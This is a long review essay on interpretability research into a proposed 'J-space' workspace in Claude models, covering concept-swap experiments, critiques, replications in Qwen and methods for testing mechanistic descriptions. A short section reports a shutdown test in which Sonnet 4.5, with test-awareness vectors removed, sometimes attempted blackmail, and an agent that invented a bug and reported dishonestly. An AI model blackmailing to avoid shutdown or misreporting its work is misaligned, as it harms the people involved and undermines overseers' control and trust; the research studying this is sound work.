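Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant":

1. Put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V.
2. Find the amounts c of each vector in the activation h, using c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V.
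3. Swap the two amounts to get c′, and set h′ = h + V(c′ − c).
4. Do this at every token position in a range of layers, and let the model continue.

An invented example shows why the second step needs more than a dot product. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, and h contains 5 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and a remainder at right angles to both. The dot products of h with the two vectors are 5.6 and 4, and the second greatly overstates the amount of "ant" because the vectors overlap. The pseudoinverse recovers 5 and 1. The swap then subtracts 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant", leaving the remainder unchanged.

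After the swap, the model answered "6". On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in both this model and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

These results could also arise if the "spider" vector contained a little of the vector for "8" and the "ant" vector a little of the vector for "6", because the swap would then insert the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which each swap worked. The swap of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If it had worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

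### Report and reasoning compared

A successful swap shows that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but not that they matter more than other ways the network represents the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore derived concept vectors without the lens, split each into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped one part at a time.

To test verbal report, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They made a vector for each item from the model's activations when it was asked to "Tell me about" that item. The reasoning test used 90 two-step questions. For this test, they averaged activations over prompts that implied the same unspoken concept in different ways.

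| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item among the five likeliest answers | Reasoning: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component only | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder only | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder only, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance in the first set of vectors and 10–15% in the second. In the report test, the researchers made every change the same size, so the component's advantage didn't come from larger changes.

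The results for report are the less surprising of the two, because the lens selects directions for their average effect on the model's words, so a component built from them should affect what the model names. The definition doesn't guarantee that the model also uses those directions for the middle step of a calculation. The last row strengthens the case that it does. When the researchers kept the concept's J-space activity at its ordinary values, most of the remainder's effect disappeared, which suggests that later layers had been using the remainder to write the new concept back into the J-space.

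This division does not hold for every decision. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with the opposite result. Before any change, a model accepted a conclusion 46.7% of the time. Swapping only the J-space component left the rate between 45.0% and 46.7%, whether the component used 5 vectors or 200. Swapping only the remainder reduced it to zero, as did swapping everything. A random change of the same size outside the J-space reduced it only to 35.0%, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result. The decisive information was outside the J-space, even though weighing evidence sounds like the deliberate reasoning that a workspace should support.

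### One change, several answers

Broadcast requires that many processes can use the same content. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by asking for different facts about the same thing. When they replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese and the continent as Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that at most one answer could have changed if each type of question used its own representation of the country.

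The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each kind and twelve swaps per question. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, and number words had the lowest success rate. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them inside it in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words. The result is good evidence that several computations can share a vector, but a 40% success rate falls far short of showing that everything in the J-space reaches every process that might use it.

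*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) raises a further question about what the receiving process does. In global workspace theory, this process combines the broadcast with its own knowledge. A process that only passed on an answer computed elsewhere would give the same outputs and fail in the same way if researchers cut the channel.

Their test swaps in a message that makes the possibilities predict different answers. In the original story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The question is where the football is. The researchers take the message about who holds it from the second story and insert it in the first:

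- If the receiver ignores the message, it answers "room".
- If the message already contains the second story's answer and the receiver relays it, it answers "kitchen".
- If the message names Bill and the receiver looks up Bill's location in its own memory, it answers "hospital".

He and Wu built small language models whose modules could communicate only through a workspace. With the swap, the four main models answered "hospital" or its equivalent in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it. Two other workspace models differed only in their training data, but one relayed information through the workspace and the other combined it there, a difference that accuracy and ablation tests did not reveal. So even a workspace deliberately built into a network may not function as global workspace theory describes.

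He and Wu did not run this test on Claude, but the country swaps give some evidence against relaying in Claude, because one "China" vector would have to contain the capital, the language and the continent to produce all those answers by itself.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

People can write grammatically without thinking about grammar. If the J-space is like a workspace, routine tasks should not need it even when they use the same information as tasks that do. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish that never mentioned the language. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the question:

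| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first three kinds of answer changed on nearly every trial, while the last two hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so a word's presence there doesn't show that the model is using it. The researchers did not alter the passage itself, so a model continuing the text could have attended directly to the Spanish words. The test therefore doesn't show that continuation makes no use of the J-space anywhere.

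A second experiment deals with that problem by changing the J-space at every position. It uses the character count that lets a model break lines at a fixed width. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked only for the number's first letter, the swap changed "F" to "S". The network had the count in each case, but changing the J-space affected the output only when the model had to state the count or do something new with it.

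The researchers also suppressed the J-space more generally. At each token, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors over a range of layers, except those for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, and measured the effect on fourteen tasks. Even the strongest suppression hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging grammar, finding the odd one out, or extracting an answer from a passage. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on analogies, ciphers, summaries, translation, trivia and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately, as one would expect if written steps can replace steps held in the J-space.

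Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a split between flexible and automatic processing, but the tasks also differ in the kind of output they require. Those on which performance held up mostly require the model to choose from a few options or copy from a text, while those on which it dropped require the model to produce its own words. Removing directions tied to words might impair that production whether or not the task needs flexible processing. Sparing the most likely next tokens protects the next word but not later ones. The experiments with Spanish and line lengths are better evidence for the split because they hold the information fixed and change only how the model uses it.

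### Capacity and sudden commitment

At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were active above the level of a random control. Dehaene and Naccache point out that most estimates put human working memory closer to three or four items. But many of the vectors overlap in meaning. After Sonnet 4.5 read the single word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean".

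Gurnee and colleagues got closer to counting separate ideas by giving the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present somewhere in the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including those it hadn't yet read. When the category changed, the old words disappeared within a few tokens. The J-space seems to hold a current topic more readily than a list of items. Butlin and colleagues add that any count based on the lens may be too low, because the lens misses concepts that have no single token.

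The theory also predicts ignition, so the researchers looked for a point at which an ambiguous input becomes one thing or the other. They replaced a country's name with a mixture of two, using the vectors that represent words at the first layer:

e = (1 − α) e(B) + α e(A).

At each layer, they then measured how far the resulting activation lay along the line from pure B to pure A. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly along this line as α rose from 0 to 1. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one end, then jumped to the other once α passed a threshold. The test used sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences.

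This measurement doesn't depend on the J-lens, yet the change occurs at the depth where the lens begins to give meaningful readings. The lower boundary of the J-space is therefore less likely to be just a product of the method. The measurement is weaker evidence for ignition, because the whole activation jumps and the J-space component jumps only slightly sooner. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, who found that activations in middle layers are generally stable within regions and change sharply between them.

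### Routes through the network

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for evidence that a transformer's weights favour J-space content, both when information passes from layer to layer and when attention heads carry it from one position to later ones.

For the first, they measured how strongly each MLP block responds to a given direction. In the middle layers, the blocks responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. Directions that individual neurons write to showed no such increase.

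For the second, they looked for attention heads that copy J-lens vectors strongly and without mixing them up, and selected the top 1% in the middle layers. Disabling these heads changed the contents of the J-space. In the most affected layers, only 67% of the top 25 words in the lens stayed there, compared with 86% after disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when random heads were disabled.

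The same heads also mattered in a test of introspection. The researchers told the model that someone might have put a thought into its activations, added the J-lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" while it read the question, and asked what it noticed. The model named the right concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% when the heads were disabled. Disabling random heads did not reduce its accuracy. This is the closest any study in this area has come to interrupting a proposed route and seeing a specific function fail.

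Butlin and colleagues find the evidence from the heads inconclusive, because the scores are averages and each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. They also think the wide influence of J-lens vectors is partly to be expected, because the method looks for influential directions. Gurnee and colleagues included a control in which they rotated the whole set of vectors, but this rules out only the shape of the set as an explanation, not how they chose the vectors. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) supports the concern. It shows that the lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those whose effects grow consistently through later layers, and that this bias explains some of the earlier results without assuming a workspace.

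### What enters, and what the lens can name

Instructions affect what is in the J-space. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in one layer and "seven" in a later one, although the copied text contained neither. A subject appeared most often when a model was told to concentrate on it, less often when it was told to ignore it, and least often when the subject wasn't mentioned. The task also matters. The word "adjective" never appeared in the lens when the model correctly predicted an adjective as the next word of a passage, but it did appear when the researchers asked for the part of speech.

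Something therefore selects what goes in, but Gurnee and colleagues did not find the mechanism. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) proposes that attention brings a hidden variable into a form the model can put into words. Until researchers know how content enters, they can't say whether the current contents help determine what enters next, which is the theory's fourth requirement.

The lens itself has several limitations:

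- It can only name concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" appears as two words that a reader has to put together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "photo", which might be part of "photoperiodism" or of some other word.
- It lists concepts without the relations between them, so it can't show who did what to whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space binds concepts to roles, and found that the lens reveals what the model reports about roles instead of the bindings themselves.
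- It mostly looks a short way ahead. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found that its average over future outputs breaks down mainly into predictions about the near future, concentrated on a few concepts.

### Differences from the theory

Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that the network outside the J-space consists of modules. The evidence for mental faculties in language models doesn't show this either, because it identifies selective neurons, not modules with their own inputs and outputs. If the network has no such modules, it is unclear what broadcasting to all modules would mean.

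The J-space also differs from the bottleneck in global workspace theory, where specialised processes depend on a narrow channel to reach one another. He and Wu's models have such a channel by design. Claude's J-space may be small, but the transformer architecture does not force information through it, because every layer can read the whole residual stream. At least nine-tenths of the variance in that stream lies outside the J-space.

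Another difference is recurrence. The brain's workspace keeps an item active through loops that feed later states back to earlier ones, whereas a transformer processes each token in a fixed sequence of layers, with no loop. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers could serve some of the same function, and that the model creates another kind of loop when it writes a token and then reads it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines the question in models that run the same layers repeatedly.

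Attention also gives a transformer much better access to the past than people have. At each layer, the model can retrieve what it computed in earlier layers at any previous token, so the J-space doesn't have to keep an item active until it is needed. "Working memory" is therefore a reasonable name for the J-space when it holds an intermediate result, such as the spider. The name is less apt if it implies that the J-space is the only place where the model can keep something for later, as working memory is in the addition example.

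### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that the phrase "global workspace" can run together. Each is stronger than the one above it:

| Claim | What it says | Their view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | Some representations are available for report, control and flexible reasoning | Strong |
| Privileged stream | Those representations form a unified whole, for instance because shared mechanisms govern how they enter and what they affect | Suggestive, but not convincing |
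| Workspace | The stream also connects modules and broadcasts to all of them | Not shown, though they don't object to the term |

They illustrate the first distinction with an imaginary model in which some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing. The lens would find both kinds, since both affect what the model says, but the two might have separate mechanisms and little influence on each other. Several results count against this possibility, though none rules it out. A new category displaces an old one, earlier steps in a calculation lead to later ones, and one group of heads carries many J-lens vectors.

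Butlin and colleagues also warn against treating the J-space as the workspace itself. They use "W-space" for whatever structure the model actually has, which might include a single direction for the concept of a dog even though the vocabulary has separate entries for "Dog", "dog" and "chien". An experiment on the J-space could therefore fail because the lens is inaccurate, even if the W-space exists.

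Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic and call the finding a landmark. They see parallels in reportability, limited capacity, wide connections and the division between deliberate and automatic processing. They also list differences, including the lack of recurrence and of dedicated workspace neurons, since the same units in Claude carry J-space content and everything else. After they asked for evidence of ignition in an early draft, Gurnee and colleagues added the experiment with mixed countries. Their agreement is valuable because they know what the theory requires, but they also developed it and discussed the work with the team while it was in progress.

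The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects the claim in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, calling the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter that summarises the essay, Hoel objects that the researchers dropped most of the theory's requirements and kept those that naturally accompany reportability. Hoel also notes that the older logit lens finds much of the same structure, and that the researchers drew the boundary between the workspace and the final layers after the fact.

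The complaint about dropped requirements is fair about modules and recurrence. But reportability alone does not imply that a model will use the same directions for unspoken steps, or that a swap will change the name of a language without changing the language of the next sentence. Those predictions could have failed, and the result on weighing evidence shows that similar ones sometimes do. The logit lens finds some of the same structure, which seems to support the workspace claim slightly because the finding then depends less on one method.

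*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, lists the existence of a global workspace in a bare language model as "debated". It describes agent programs as closer to global workspace theory, since many have a shared memory that supplies separate modules for perception, planning and action. That memory is part of the agent architecture rather than the network.

### Content the model doesn't write down

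If some of a model's reasoning passes through the J-space, an overseer could learn about steps that never appear in its output. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on a test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model never tried to blackmail the executive in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the vectors for "fake", "fictional" and related words, it attempted blackmail 13 times, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

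The second figure makes the first harder to interpret. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote the third response, points out that the change may simply have stopped the model from writing such words, and that what a model writes affects what it does next. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a suspicion the model hasn't written down.

Another experiment tested whether training a model on what it says when interrupted also changes how it behaves when nobody interrupts, as it should if silent reasoning uses representations of what the model might say. The researchers took unfinished tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on answers that applied ethical principles. They then tested it without the question, on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average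 dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing J-lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but left the untrained model's score at 0.25, so the improvement on this test depended on those vectors. On a second test, of deceptive role-play, removing them reversed only part of the improvement. Nanda doubts that the training result supports this account in particular, because other theories of how language models work could have predicted it.

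### Nanda's replication in Qwen

Nanda accepts that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results, but takes no strong view on whether it resembles a global workspace. Nanda expects such a space for engineering reasons. A model that answers a two-step question has to store the first result, and only the residual stream carries it from one layer to the next. If many circuits produce or use the same concept, sharing one direction for it is efficient, much as programs share a common interface. Since models often output the word for a concept, the direction may come to line up with that word.

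This explanation accounts for a shared format without requiring modules, competition or ignition. It predicts many of the same results as the workspace explanation, including the swaps from France to China.

Together with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda tried to reproduce the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They calculated the lens from only 25 short prompts. The results were mixed:

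| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Separate early, middle and late layers | Present but less clear, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Multilingual questions and typing errors | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as replicated |
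| Two-step factual questions | Swaps had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The two-step result matters most because it was the strongest evidence in Claude that the J-space does more than support report. Nanda suggests that the Qwen questions were too easy. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might separately work out "something French" and "a capital city", then add the two to get Paris without first identifying France. Swapping France for another country would then work only because the vectors for France and Paris are related. In Claude, in the layers before the answer formed, swapping the intermediate concept was more effective than swapping the answer. This counts against Nanda's explanation in Claude, but it remains possible in Qwen. The failures with rhymes and arithmetic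 could be due to experimental error or a weaker model, as Nanda says, but they also leave it uncertain how far the findings extend beyond Claude.

The team did find something new in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases. On ambiguous sentences, such as a pun or a line of verse without context, the lens often showed tokens meaning "what does this mean" or "this sentence". Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a poem in rhyme. For example, the steered model took the remark that a boiled egg is "hard to beat" as praise for breakfast. Removing the tokens' vectors had little effect, and Nanda describes the finding as preliminary. If it holds up, the J-space in Qwen contains signs of what the network is doing with a sentence as well as what the sentence is about.

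Evidence from other models is still limited. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a broad division between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also processes images, even with a lens calculated from one prompt. This supports the claim about layers, but it doesn't test whether the model uses what the lens shows to reason.

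## Tests that separate an architectural description from an analogy

A loose analogy is a description that would fit whatever the network did. For example, calling the residual stream a working memory would fit even a network with random weights. The claims about pointers, modules and a workspace are easier to prove wrong, and some of their predictions have already failed, as when Nanda tried to replicate the workspace results in Qwen.

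### Six tests

Suppose a researcher claims that a language model keeps the current topic in a single store, which many tasks read. Six tests bear on whether this is more than an analogy:

1. The description forbids something. With a single store, one swap should change the answer to every question that depends on the topic. Answers that stay the same count against it. If the researcher replies that those questions must use another store, the claim no longer forbids anything.
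2. Researchers find the parts by one property and test them on others. They might find the store by comparing activations on texts about cooking and football. It counts against the claim if those activations differ between the texts but have no influence on later answers.
3. Interventions have selective effects compared with matched controls. It counts against the claim if an equally large change elsewhere in the network does as much to answers about the topic, or if changing the store also ruins the model's grammar.
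4. The description beats a named rival. Here the rival might be that each task looks back at the topic words in the text. If the rival predicts the same results, they give no reason to believe in a store.
5. The description predicts what will happen on new tasks and in new models before anyone looks. It counts against the claim if researchers have to find a different store each time.
6. The description helps someone find a fault or build a better system. It counts against the claim if engineers who have the description do no better than engineers without it.

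A rival explanation is useful only where it makes a different prediction. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender. The model might represent gender directly or rely on the person's profession. Both explanations are reproducible, so deciding which one to act on requires testing the model on unfamiliar inputs where their predictions differ.

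*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, warns that the kind of ablation affects whether a circuit seems faithful and can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. A result that appears under only one kind of ablation is therefore weak support for an architectural description.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Most interpretability studies test a description by intervening on the network. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether examining a model's internals on familiar inputs can predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones.

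Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets. The training examples fitted two rules equally well. For a string of length n, let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position j.

- Counting rule: the totals match, so o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting rule: the totals match, and closing brackets never get ahead, so o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position.

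The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither. Only the counting rule accepts "())(", and the training set contained no such strings. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed on the new kind. Some one-layer models judged the new strings by the first bracket alone, although they could not have used that shortcut on the familiar ones.

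To predict which rule a model would use, the researchers looked at where its attention heads attended at the end of a familiar string. Some heads distinguished the positions where the running count of closing brackets exceeded that of opening brackets, which is the information the nesting rule needs. Models with at least one such head usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned that rule.

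Li and colleagues then removed the patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Use of the nesting rule declined, as expected, in models whose heads consistently favoured the offending positions. But it increased in models with another type of head, whose preference depended on the last bracket. Those heads predicted use of the nesting rule just as well, yet they interfered with it. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned English statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would follow, but ablating it changed almost nothing.

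A diagram that labelled the interfering heads "nesting component" would therefore predict the model's behaviour correctly but be wrong about the component. Li and colleagues accept this because they want to infer the rule, whether or not the pattern implements it. An architectural description also assigns roles to parts, so it must pass the intervention test too.

The study also exposes a weakness in ablation, since a part that seems unnecessary on ordinary inputs may matter a great deal on unusual ones. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the correlation between its effects on familiar and new strings was just 0.24.

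Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict individual mistakes. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks for which earlier work had identified all or part of the algorithm. In one, the model says whether a price lies between two limits, and the algorithm compares the price with each limit separately. The most successful method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

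1. Record the activations that hold one of the algorithm's variables on the new input.
2. Copy them into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. See how often the output becomes what the algorithm predicts. The more often it does, the more likely the model's answer to the new input is to be correct.

The researchers scored each method by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. On familiar price questions, an ordinary probe of the prompt's last token scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When lira signs replaced the dollar signs, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. On the indirect-object task with names from another language, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, while the model's own confidence scored at most 0.767. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten sets of altered prompts.

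The method predicted mistakes less well where researchers knew less about the algorithm. On familiar questions from a broad multiple-choice exam, the model's confidence predicted them better (0.810 against 0.785). The questions had little in common except their format, so researchers' account of the algorithm was very incomplete. Some activations in early layers passed the swap test but still predicted mistakes badly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

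The two studies seem to disagree about whether a useful predictor has to play a causal role because they predicted different things. Li and colleagues compared many models and predicted which rule each had learned. A side effect of learning the rule is enough to predict that. Huang and colleagues predicted which inputs a single model would answer incorrectly, which depends on whether the model carries out the algorithm on each input.

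*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that sets a harder test. Entrants must judge whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem would also solve altered versions of it. In trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of its activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither baseline uses an account of the model's parts, so an architectural description can be tested by whether it predicts better than they do.

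### From one model to another

A description can be accurate for one model and not apply to any other. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways parts of two models might correspond. They might have the same function, lie at a similar depth, appear at a similar stage of training, have similar relations to other parts, or occupy a similar region of weight or activation space.

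Trott tested two of these, depth and timing, on attention heads that attend to the preceding token. The 36 models covered four sizes in the Pythia family, each trained nine times from different random starting points. At every size, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. A single curve for all the models explained 95% of the variation in their strongest head's score during training. Larger models developed the heads earlier and more sharply. The heads' depth was much less consistent.

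A part's function and connections matter more to an architectural description than its layer, because a part can keep both in a different layer. Trott measured only where the attention heads attended, which doesn't establish what the heads do, and all the models had the same training data. A stricter test is whether the same parts appear in unrelated model families. Yang and colleagues' three types of pattern-completing head passed this test by appearing in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

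### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

Researchers can also try their methods on a system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

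"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested a simulated chip on three video games, removing one transistor at a time. Of these removals, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. Only some of the games needed the few hundred remaining transistors. A researcher who didn't know the chip might call some of these "Donkey Kong transistors", but they carry out simple functions, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game. That label would pass a test of selective damage on these three games, but it would probably fail on a fourth.

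The other methods also found real patterns without explaining the chip:

| Method | What it recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | A group that controls three registers, the chip's small internal stores | How the chip processes information. It also suggested several types of transistor, when there is only one physical type |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong relationships for a few transistors | None of the five examples had a direct role in setting the brightness |
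| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Influence of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, the influence of the accumulator on the registers |
| Summarising all activity in six components | The clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | What the chip does with the information |

None of them revealed the chip's architecture: the fetch-execute cycle, and the registers and arithmetic unit that every program shares.

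Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and they describe their use of the methods as naive. Their study is a good reason to distrust maps based only on ablation or correlation, but it doesn't test interchange interventions, which copy a value from one run into another to check a specific prediction.

### Transformers with known circuits

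Compiled transformers offer a check closer to language models. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) turns short programs into transformer weights. An operation that acts on each token separately becomes an MLP block, and one that collects information from other positions becomes an attention head.

One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given "x a c x", the MLP block marks the tokens 1, 0, 0, 1. The attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The marks and the averages each have their own dimension in the residual stream, so anyone can check whether an interpretability method finds them.

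These networks are unusually easy to read because most of their weights are zero and their features don't overlap. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic networks to carry out known programs. They began with an existing method that assigns each part of the program to a part of the network and trains the network to respond to swaps as the program would, but this method was not strict enough.

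In an invented example of the problem, the program computes 3x + 2. The network adds three parts, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x, and only A corresponds to anything in the program. The base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 4.

| Part taken from the source | Network's output | Output the program predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 + 1 − 1 = 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 |

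A passes every swap test, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, but B and C also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for such effects during training. Checking the parts that a description leaves out is just as important for a network that wasn't built to match the description.

They used 16 of their 86 networks to compare ways of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. In earlier comparisons, based mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, the two had performed about equally. A fast method based on gradients did poorly, but a refined version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

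Newer methods recover most of the connections in such networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on models with known circuits and tested it on 16 cases it had not seen. Its median AUC for telling true connections from false ones was 0.946. The middle half of the scores ranged from 0.841 to 0.980, so some circuits were much harder to find. A method fitted to each case separately had a median of 0.950.

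Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so nobody can measure success there in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity, and that results on synthetic networks may not transfer to naturally trained ones. Gupta and colleagues regard their networks as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a large model.

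*InterpBench* is also limited as a test of architectural claims because each of its networks runs one small program, so it can't show whether a method would recognise a part that several tasks share. A suitable test set would include some networks in which two programs share a store and others in which each program has its own, and a method would have to tell the two kinds of network apart.

### Thresholds and competition

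Dehaene and Naccache proposed experiments of this more demanding kind for the workspace claim. In one, researchers would show a picture at different levels of contrast to a model that accepts images. If ignition occurs, activity in early layers should rise steadily with the contrast, while activity in the J-space should stay low and then jump. At the threshold contrast, the picture should enter the J-space fully on some trials and hardly at all on others. A smooth rise in the J-space, or a single cluster of middling values at the threshold, would count against ignition.

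A transformer normally computes the same activations each time it reads the same input, so the trials would need small differences, such as random noise in the picture. A jump would be only moderate evidence, because any part of a network that sorts inputs into two categories may respond steeply near the boundary. The experiment with mixtures of two countries has the same limitation.

The other proposed test is whether items compete for entry to the workspace. If the workspace has little room, one item should hinder another, and a model that has to hold two concepts at once should perform worse. In people, attending to one thing can delay the perception of another by hundreds of milliseconds. Claude's performance on arithmetic fell moderately when it also had to hold a concept in mind. This fits the prediction, but the extra instruction could also cause a moderate fall.

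To test a third suggestion, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for the implied concept in the later workspace layers made the model less likely to name the concept under both instructions. Removing it in the earlier layers hardly affected the model's answers when it was asked to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to name the concept when it was supposed to avoid it. If the early vector were only a disposition to say "France", removing it should have made that mistake rarer.

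### A worked interference test

Competition can also help to decide between an architecture in which all demanding tasks share a store and one in which each kind of task has its own. The experiment below is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented.

A model reads a text and silently keeps a running total of the prices in it. It also does a second task, which is easy in one condition, demanding and numerical in another, and demanding and verbal in the third. The texts and instructions are equally long in all three conditions, and each condition has 400 questions about the total.

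| Companion task | Accuracy if there is one shared store | Accuracy if stores are separate | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word at the end (easy) | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Keep a second running total (same kind) | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Keep track of who is in the room (different kind) | 67% | 88% | 85% |

Interference, the fall in accuracy from the easy condition, is 88 − 67 = 21 points for the task of the same kind and 88 − 85 = 3 points for the task of a different kind. The ratio of the second to the first is 3/21, or about 0.14. It should be near 1 if there is one shared store and near 0 if the stores are separate. With 400 questions in each condition, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 2.4 points, so that difference may be due to chance. The invented result favours separate stores.

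Three checks would be needed before accepting that conclusion:

- The verbal task has to be demanding enough. It should interfere with another verbal task about as much as the two totals interfere with each other.
- The model must not simply have mixed up the totals. If its wrong answers are usually the other total, it kept both numbers and failed to bind them to the right question, which doesn't show that a store was full.
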